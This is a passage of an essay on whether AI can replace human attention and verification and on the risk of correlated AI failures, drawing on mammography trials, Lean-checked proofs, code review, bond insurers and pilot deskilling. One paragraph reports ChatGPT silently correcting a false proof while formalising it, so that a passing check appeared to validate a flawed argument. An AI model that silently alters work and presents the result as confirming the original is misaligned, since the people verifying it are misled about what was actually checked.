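Breast screening, like the control rooms Bainbridge described, requires people to stay alert while very little happens. A radiologist may look at two hundred healthy women's X-rays for every cancer, and people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. A program applies the same calculation to every image, so a run of healthy scans doesn't make it more likely to miss the next cancer. A hospital can also run more copies of the program when the queue grows.

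The best test of whether this helps patients is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

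Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent because most scans now needed only one reader. They still detected 29 per cent more cancers without raising more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post. The detection rate was about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. A better measure is how many cancers the screening missed. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the results with their colleagues:

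| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women with cancer whom screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial by Gommers and colleagues was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand, and it did. It does not establish that AI cut interval cancers by 12 per cent, as headlines announced, because the numbers were small enough for chance to explain the difference. The data fit anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. With AI, there were also 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21 per cent fewer large tumours, which suggests that the extra cancers found at screening included dangerous ones.

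This is strong evidence that a machine can supply much of the attention a demanding job requires. In MASAI, however, a radiologist still read every scan. AI replaced most of the second readings, so the trial supports using fewer human readings but provides little evidence about using none. The radiologists were also fairly experienced and had trained before AI arrived. Nobody tested how well they read scans without AI afterwards, although researchers have run that kind of test on doctors who perform colonoscopies.

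AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the paper's lead author, as saying that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and so shorten waiting times. Using the time that way would give hospitals more attention to spare in a crisis, but employing fewer radiologists instead would leave them with less.

A monitor that never tires can still perform badly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the hospital they studied, it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Nurses or doctors had to spend time on each alert, so the program used up human attention as well as supplying it. Cancer screening suits AI better because the question is always the same and researchers can eventually find out who had cancer.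 People watching a ward also notice things that no one asked them to look for, such as a patient who has stopped talking to visitors.

### Verification by formal proof

Some claims in AI-generated work can be checked without relying on any AI system. The clearest examples are mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs by people or machines.

The author states the theorem in Lean's exact notation, then derives it from axioms and previously proved results. A small program called the kernel accepts the derivation only if every step obeys the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). If the author had written 2(m × n) instead, the kernel would reject the proof,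 whether the author was a professor or an AI system.

How the author found the proof doesn't matter. An AI system may have made a million wrong guesses first, but the kernel rejects them all. Anyone can rerun the check, and the kernel is short enough for specialists to examine. Lean also lets an author temporarily leave a step unproved by using the keyword "sorry", which readers can search for to see whether a proof has gaps.

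In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had been open for at least ten years. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, published by noze, reports that each came with a Lean proof, and Quartz (2026) noted that none of the proofs contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost of that computing at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and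 solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

This time only about 42 per cent of the main results, some 156 of the 372, had a complete Lean proof. The others had only a written argument. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs. A complete formalisation would have caught this kind of sign error before publication.

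The unchecked manuscripts left mathematicians with a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that had no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

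AI companies cannot always judge such proofs themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. It concluded from experts' comments that at least five of its attempts were probably right, but the experts also found an error in an attempt OpenAI had been confident about, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports.

A Lean proof also leaves some checking to people. The kernel checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what the author intended. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

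A valid Lean proof also doesn't make the accompanying written proof valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT silently corrected the factors and produced a proof that passed the check. Someone who saw only that it passed would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

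They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's. People can therefore trust the theorem without a reliable explanation of why it is true.

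This weakens the sceptics' case only slightly, because reading a formal statement closely takes far less time than checking a hundred-page proof. Lean still saves most of the labour, but someone has to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the statement is the right one and whether the result is new or interesting.

When a result has no public formal proof, people rely on experts instead. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

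### Software flaws that maintainers can reproduce

Software security has no proof-checking kernel to settle every question, but someone who reports a flaw can often supply an input that makes the program crash. The program's maintainers can then confirm the crash by running the program on that input. Their confirmation is better evidence than an AI company's count of the flaws its model has found.

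By early 2026, confirmed cases of AI finding software flaws had become common. Experts have spent decades examining OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Its January 2026 security release fixed twelve flaws, all found by the security company AISLE using an AI system. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. These flaws had survived years of human review, so in these cases AI added to the verification people could already do.

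Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, has seen both good and bad effects of AI. In autumn 2025 a researcher sent him a long list of possible defects found with AI tools, which led the project to make about fifty corrections. At the same time, people hoping for a reward were using chatbots to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg wrote that the share of security reports that proved genuine had fallen from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent. He ended the reward scheme in January 2026 because the false reports were wearing out the volunteers who had to read them.

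The researcher who sent the useful list had first picked through the tools' output. AI made the maintainers' work easier when someone competent had filtered the results this way, but unfiltered results added to their work.

### Claims without a formal checker

Most claims that matter in medicine, law and politics cannot be checked the way a theorem or a software crash can. No program can derive from axioms that a shadow on a scan is a tumour, that a contract is fair or that a tax caused unemployment. In the MASAI trial, researchers needed more than 100,000 women and about two years of waiting to find out how many cancers each kind of screening had missed. A doctor who has to decide about one patient this afternoon cannot check the decision that way.

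AI can still help to check such claims. It can look up whether a court case exists or compare a summary with its source, although a chatbot may find little reliable material about this morning's events. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that, in trials of a Google AI reviewing tool at two computer science conferences, 35.4 per cent of researchers with theoretical papers said it had found gaps that took them more than an hour to fix. These researchers knew their subject, so they could tell a real gap from a false alarm, whereas a reader with less knowledge would have had to trust the tool.

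The volume of work makes it tempting to rely on AI for attention and verification. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers used to treat careful prose as a sign of careful research. This worked while good prose took effort, but now one author can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read. He expects AI systems to end up both writing papers and reviewing them.

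Something close to this has already happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026 output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

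| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, so careful human attention did not grow as the work to be reviewed multiplied. Reviewers approved most of the rest without comment.

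Sceptics can point out that the share of changes developers later reversed did not rise, and that authors did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes any more often than with new features. Automated review may have been good enough. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so results may differ at other firms.

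Engineers also learn how a system works by reviewing one another's changes, a benefit these figures leave out. If a fifth of changes now skip the human review they would previously have had, fewer people will know the code when it breaks. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

### Which conditions the evidence supports

The evidence chiefly supports the first of the four conditions for harmless depletion, that the substitute does the job as well as the people did. The support is strongest for theorems with complete formal proofs and for the second reading of mammograms, and weaker for professional work in which rare mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Sceptics can also argue that the second condition, availability, is partly met, because AI has reached clinics and software projects that had no expert available.

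But all these studies measured AI while it was running normally, so they do not show whether it would be available during an outage or a crisis, or whether it would fail when a fallback was needed. The fourth condition, that the substitute does not depend on the reserve it replaces, also remains open. The developers of the AI system in MASAI trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, and such systems learn from diagnoses that radiologists and pathologists have made. Stenberg's volunteers, Morgan Stanley's programmers and the mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts had likewise acquired their judgment largely by doing the work that AI is now taking over.

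## The argument that substitutes fail together when they are needed

Critics of AI substitution can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about how well AI does its work, but they object to judging it by average performance. A clinic draws on its reserve only on unusual days, so the relevant measure is how often the AI fails on those days, which a good average does not show.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that societies have survived shocks because their many institutions failed for unrelated reasons, so when some failed, others could carry on. If thousands of institutions hand their work to AI systems from a few companies, their failures may become linked.

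### The expected harm

The argument can be written as a short formula:

Expected harm = P(need) × P(substitute fails, given need) × extra loss

P(need) is the probability that the clinic needs a fallback on a given day, perhaps because a bus crash has brought in an unusually large number of urgent scans. The middle term is the probability that the AI fails on such a day. The extra loss is how much worse that failure is because the clinic has no human reserve.

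Suppose the clinic needs a fallback on 1 day in 100 and the AI fails on 1 day in 200. Over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, the clinic will need a fallback on roughly 200 days and the AI will fail on roughly 100. About one of those failures will fall on a day of need if the two are independent, compared with all 100 if the AI fails only when the clinic needs a fallback.

| When the AI fails | Chance that it fails on a day of need | How often need and failure coincide |
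|---|---|---|
| Independently of need | 0.5% | 1 day in 20,000 |
| One failure in ten falls on a day of need | 5% | 1 day in 2,000 |
| Every failure falls on a day of need | 50% | 1 day in 200 |

The AI works on 99.5 per cent of days in every row, so its supplier could truthfully advertise the same reliability in each case. But need and failure coincide a hundred times as often in the last row as in the first. If each coincidence costs £1 million more than it would have with capable doctors in reserve, the expected extra cost is £50 a day in the first row and £5,000 a day in the last.

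### How need and failure become linked

Several systems may share a cause of failure. The clinic might have a second program as a backup and an agreement to send scans to the next town. But if both programs and the other hospital all rely on the same AI model, one fault in that model removes all three options. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways.

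*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when many firms build services on the same few models, they share a dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. The paper notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this concentration as a way AI could threaten the financial system.

Shared causes also undo the usual benefit of several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques for AI, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but if they always fail together it is 10 per cent, the same as with a single technique.

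Sometimes the event that creates the need also disables the AI. A storm can injure people and cut the clinic's connection to the data centre. A new lung disease can cause a similar failure without damaging any equipment. The clinic needs expert judgment because the scans look unfamiliar, but the program, which learned from scans of older diseases, misreads them while appearing to run normally.

In other cases the AI's failure is the emergency. If a program reads most scans without a doctor, the clinic may not need its doctors until the program breaks down. Every failure then creates a day of need, as in the last row of the table. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position, and *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns that professionals who have never practised a task could be too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* mentions a run of failures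 at Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Internal documents linked them to AI-assisted code changes, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault.

### Wrong-way risk and the bond insurers

In finance, wrong-way risk is the danger that a firm will owe more just as it becomes less able to pay. *Wrong way risk*, a sponsored article on the trade site Risk.net, gives an extreme example in which a bank buys from a company the right to sell that company's shares at a fixed price. The right is worth most if the shares collapse, but by then the company may be bankrupt.

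The best-known case is the bond insurers before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies such as Ambac and MBIA guaranteed to pay investors a bond's interest and principal if the issuer could not. They began with the bonds of American towns and cities, which rarely default, so they paid few claims and earned the top credit rating, AAA. Any bond they insured received the same rating.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008), a briefing for the US Congress, says that investors valued this partly because financial institutions could hold less capital against AAA securities than against riskier ones. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, so it is a reserve, and the guarantee substituted for part of it.

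In the 1990s the insurers also began to guarantee securities made from pools of loans. The loans later included subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Banks divided each pool into slices that would bear losses in order, then combined slices from many pools into new securities. The safest slices of these new securities were supposed to be almost free of risk. ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a report by the derivatives industry's trade association, recounts that a unit of the insurance group AIG guaranteed such slices until 2005, then pulled back because it saw lending standards falling. The bond insurers took its place. Because of their high ratings, they generally refused to hand over collateral as the securities they had insured lost value.

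The securities looked safe because successful loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, found that borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

The guarantees should have gained value, since they covered the losses. ISDA gives an example of what happened instead. A bank's insured securities fall in value from $5 billion to $3 billion, so the guarantee should be worth $2 billion. But the insurer has made the same promise to many other banks and cannot pay them all, so the bank expects to recover only a quarter of what it is owed. It writes off $1.5 billion and is left with a guarantee worth $500 million.

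ISDA estimated that twelve large banks wrote off about $54 billion on such guarantees between 2007 and 2010. Merrill Lynch's share was $13.5 billion, more than a third of its shareholders' equity in 2006. Buying from several insurers gave little protection, because they had insured the same kind of security. Citigroup had cover from at least five and still wrote off $7.5 billion. When an insurer lost its AAA rating, the bonds it had insured could lose theirs too, even if they had nothing to do with mortgages.

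The insurers' record had looked excellent, but it came mostly from municipal bonds and from years without a nationwide housing crash. As late as March 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, many in the industry still said the insurers were not in serious trouble, partly because they insured only highly rated bonds. By 2011 most insurers of bonds had gone out of business.

The guarantees had some value. ISDA points out that the insurers absorbed some losses the banks would otherwise have borne, and that the banks lost far more on the mortgages themselves, about $204 billion. But this compares having a guarantee with having nothing. The better comparison is with the capital that the guarantees had allowed banks to do without. That capital would have absorbed losses whether or not an insurer could pay.

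Need and failure were also more closely linked for the bond insurers than they usually are for AI. A fall in house prices increased what the insurers owed and destroyed their ability to pay it, whereas a hospital's busiest night does not in itself make a program worse at reading scans. The bond insurers show that a substitute with a long record of reliability can fail when people need it most, but anyone who makes the same claim about an AI system has to identify what would make it fail at that moment.

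### Applications to AI

In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) applies the argument to companies that replace staff with AI. In his account, managers see AI produce plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the ability behind that work, so they hire fewer people, especially juniors. The company keeps up its output, but fewer of its employees know how its systems came to be the way they are. This shortage matters only when something breaks, and the company may then no longer be able to recover.

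Rohde offers no new data. His main evidence that output can mislead is a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Programming tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. His point about recovery could still hold if AI made everyone faster, but it needs evidence from companies in trouble. He acknowledges that AI can strengthen well-run teams that keep human review, and criticizes companies that use it to justify thinner staffing and less training.

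Other papers from 2026 extend the argument from companies to society. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the risks of human–AI work rarely occur alone and can trigger one another, so repairing one component may leave the cause of the problem in place. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that if AI weakens the ways people and institutions notice, challenge and correct mistakes, even a modest error rate can do widespread damage, because errors spread further before anyone stops them. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's ability to correct errors.

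*Cognitive Debt* puts the idea into an economic model. A person's exposure to lost skill is κ × z × b, where b is the amount of skill they have lost, z is the severity of a shock and κ is a constant. On an ordinary day z is zero, so the exposure is zero regardless of how much skill they have lost. In the model, companies might rely on AI too much even if each makes a sensible choice, because a company that uses more AI raises the chance that everyone fails together but bears only part of the resulting loss. It also puts pressure on competitors to do the same and reduces the total stock of unaided skill that society relies on for verification. These conclusions follow from the model's assumption that AI systems make the same errors at the same time, so they are not evidence that real systems do.

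### Why insurers have tried to exclude AI losses

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether AI failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 25. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer faces no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is ten claims a year in both cases, but an insurer with money set aside for only 25 would go bankrupt in the bad year.

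Many insurers are trying to protect themselves against this possibility. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed especially broad wording, which would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

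These applications are weaker evidence of joint failure than they first appear. Insurers might want exclusions even if every failure were independent, because they have little data on AI losses, cannot easily see how their customers use AI and face a rapidly growing number of lawsuits. AIG, which had guaranteed mortgage securities before the crisis, obtained permission to exclude AI losses but says it has no current plans to do so. Some specialist insurers cover AI, though CSIS reports that they cover only up to $25–50 million per customer.

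Chubb's approach is more revealing because it treats joint failures separately. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once. This suggests that the insurer thinks it can manage individual AI losses but not simultaneous ones. The exclusion does not show how likely simultaneous losses are, or that they would happen when clients needed a fallback, although a client in trouble could get less help from others if the same failure had hit them too.

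### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that making the AI more reliable limits the harm no matter when it fails, because need and failure cannot coincide more often than the AI fails. If the clinic's program failed on 1 day in 20,000, the clinic would be no worse off than in the first row of the table, even if every failure fell on a day of need. That hundredfold gain in reliability would cancel the whole effect of the correlation.

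This is a strong reply if the AI is becoming more reliable and not only more capable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of how much a firm should keep its workers involved as AI improves, treats the two separately. Capability determines how much better the AI's work is than a worker's, while reliability determines how often workers have to do the job alone. A more capable model may be no more reliable. The extra loss may also grow as the AI improves, because a clinic with a very dependable program has less reason to pay for doctors to practise. Better reliability reduces the expected harm only if it improves faster than the extra loss grows.

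The second part of the reply is that organisations can buy from varied suppliers and keep spare systems. Two independent programs that each fail on 1 day in 200 would fail together on only 1 day in 40,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses catastrophic risks from AI, accepts that more automation does not necessarily make an economy less stable, and that redundancy, diversification and reliable fallbacks can make it more resilient. But different suppliers' programs may not be independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, concludes that adding more providers would not remove the main cause of the agents' joint failures.

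Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to drawing conclusions about decisions that affect people from farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. They doubt that using one algorithm for all hiring or lending makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, and they find that considerations of people's agency count both for and against monoculture. Their argument is a good reason not to treat monoculture as harmful in itself. But it concerns who gets jobs and loans, and a shared algorithm that is acceptable by that standard could still fail and leave every employer without a working system at the same time.

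People can fail together too. An epidemic that fills a hospital also makes its doctors ill, and when a crash happens at four in the morning, the staff are tired but the program is unaffected. The correlation can therefore favour AI, and many financial contracts have a similarly favourable correlation. *Wrong way risk* gives the example of a gold producer that protects itself against a fall in the gold price. It has to pay out when the price rises, which is also when its gold is worth most. If doctors do worse than usual on the days they are needed and the program does not, having no human reserve adds less to the loss than the doctors' ordinary performance would suggest.

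Finally, sceptics might expect companies to return to using people if joint failures became common. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) models why this could be difficult in financial markets. In earlier models, risk falls as soon as traders stop copying one another, but here their own judgment also deteriorates while they rely on AI. As a result, conditions that would once have kept them from adopting AI are no longer enough to make them give it up. How serious this is depends on how quickly people can recover their skills, which the model cannot establish.

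### Evidence that would decide between them

Each part of the formula requires different evidence. To estimate how often AI fails when it is needed, researchers would have to match records of AI failures with records of emergencies and test the systems on unusual cases. To find out whether a second supplier helps, they could compare how often two systems fail on the same case with the rate expected if their errors were independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of this kind across whole populations of AI systems, as financial regulators already monitor risks that banks share. Drills with the AI switched off would show how large the extra loss is.

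Records from a single clinic would not be enough, since it would see a coincidence only about once in 55 years if need and failure were independent. A thousand clinics with the rates in the example should see about 18 coincidences a year if the two are independent and about 1,800 if every failure falls on a day of need, a difference that would be easy to detect. But this comparison works only if the clinics fail separately. If they all depend on one model that breaks down for everyone once in twenty years, they could report almost no coincidences for nineteen years and then a thousand in a day.

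## The argument for keeping part of the human reserve

A clinic can use an AI program to read scans in daily work and keep a few doctors in practice at reading them unaided, as insurance against a failure it doesn't expect. People who favour such a partial reserve accept the sceptics' evidence that AI often does the job better. They also accept the critics' point that good average performance is little guide to performance on the worst days. They would pay to maintain human skill only where failure would do serious harm and people would have no time to relearn.

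Whether this is worth the money depends on how well the reserve works. In the earlier example, the expected loss from having no capable doctors was £50 a day if the AI failed independently of need, £500 if one failure in ten fell on a day of need, and £5,000 if all of them did. If keeping enough doctors in practice costs £300 a day and they always prevent the loss, the reserve is worth its cost in the second and third cases. If they prevent the loss only half the time, it is worth £250 a day in the second case, which is less than it costs.

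Pilots and sailors have relied on automation for decades, so their experience is the best evidence of which skills last and how people perform when they have to take over.

### Which flying skills fade

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

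Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects pilots' skills. They put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away one automatic system after another. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All had learned to fly by hand without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, but only two still practised this even occasionally.

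The pilots still flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Partial automation could be worse than none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in 2 of 32 with the flight director off.

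The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the computer that normally follows the route. They had all learned to use the beacons but no longer practised with them.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
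| Staying above the minimum safe height | 3 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. Almost all of the others tuned the equipment correctly, so most had not forgotten how to work it. But they had stopped checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, tasks the computer usually did for them.

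The experimenters also switched off the warnings that normally identify a failed instrument, then made instruments fail. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often did not work out what. When every airspeed reading became false at once, all but one pilot let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the rest had between four and thirteen. Those who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

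The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that pilots can keep a skill by paying close attention while a machine does the work, but less attentive pilots may have been worse navigators to begin with. The study had only 16 volunteers and no earlier scores to compare them with, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots lost because of automation.

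People keep some skills for years with little practice, which is encouraging for a partial reserve. But the pilots in the study had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back that early training. The skills that faded were also the ones a crew needs most when the automation fails in a way nobody has rehearsed.

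### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 the crew of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris had to use these skills over the Atlantic. The plane crashed into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that searchers recovered almost two years after the crash.

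The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10 a.m. ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, which surprised the co-pilots. One of them pulled the nose up sharply while trying to level the wings, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and, within a minute, began to stall.

None of the three speed displays was wrong for more than about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. They needed to lower the nose to recover. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

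The aircraft's automation made the crew's task harder. Its computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message that explicitly said so. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its reading of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid and silenced the stall warning, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore set the warning off again, and at least twice the co-pilot reacted by pulling the nose back up.

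Neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude in training, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew what to do. Much of the problem was that they had never learned the skills they needed (never-skilling), rather than that they had lost them (deskilling).

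Sceptics can point out that the crew turned a brief sensor fault into a stall. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds and found that if the co-pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its height and the angle of its nose would have changed little.

The BEA also examined 13 similar failures on other flights. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept the aircraft within safe limits and later got the autopilot back. This supports keeping pilots who can take over. But four crews misunderstood the problem, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the written procedure for it. The good outcomes reassured airlines and regulators, who overlooked that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure.

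The BEA concluded that the plan for such failures depended on the assumption that pilots would steady the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. On Air France 447, the pilots' failure to steady the aircraft also stopped them from understanding the fault. The BEA called this a "common failure mode" because losing one human safeguard had disabled the next. A reserve of several people with several skills can still fail all at once if the same shock overwhelms them.

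### Regulation and the fall in fatal accidents

The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and that their training include surprises. American rules now require airline pilots to practise skills in a simulator that the Air France crew had not practised, including flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall.

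*Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that every pilot be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, whether or not that pilot is at the controls, and that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. The FAA lists this advice as active, but it is not binding, and airlines can meet the underlying training rules in other ways. The advice amounts to keeping a partial reserve, since the autopilot does most of the flying and pilots practise when conditions are good.

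Sceptics can reply that flying became far safer while pilots did less of it by hand. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, some 39 times lower. Airbus's own accident statistics also show that aircraft whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits have had the fewest crashes from loss of control. Even if automation has eroded manual skill, it has saved many more lives than can have been lost through that erosion.

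This is a good argument against flying less automated aircraft, but hardly anyone proposes that. It is weaker against keeping a partial reserve, because the airlines kept one throughout. Every airliner still carried at least two pilots trained to fly it, so the accident figures cannot show how safe flying would have been without capable pilots. They also cannot show what automation achieved alone, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and crew teamwork improved over the same decades.

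Accident figures also leave out most of the occasions when pilots successfully took over. The 13 crews the BEA studied, for example, are not in the fatal accident figures because nobody died. In January 2009, a US Airways jet hit birds over New York and lost thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The Airbus's computers helped keep it from stalling. The airlines' record therefore supports both using automation heavily and keeping pilots, but it cannot show how small the human reserve could safely become.

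### Navigation without satellites

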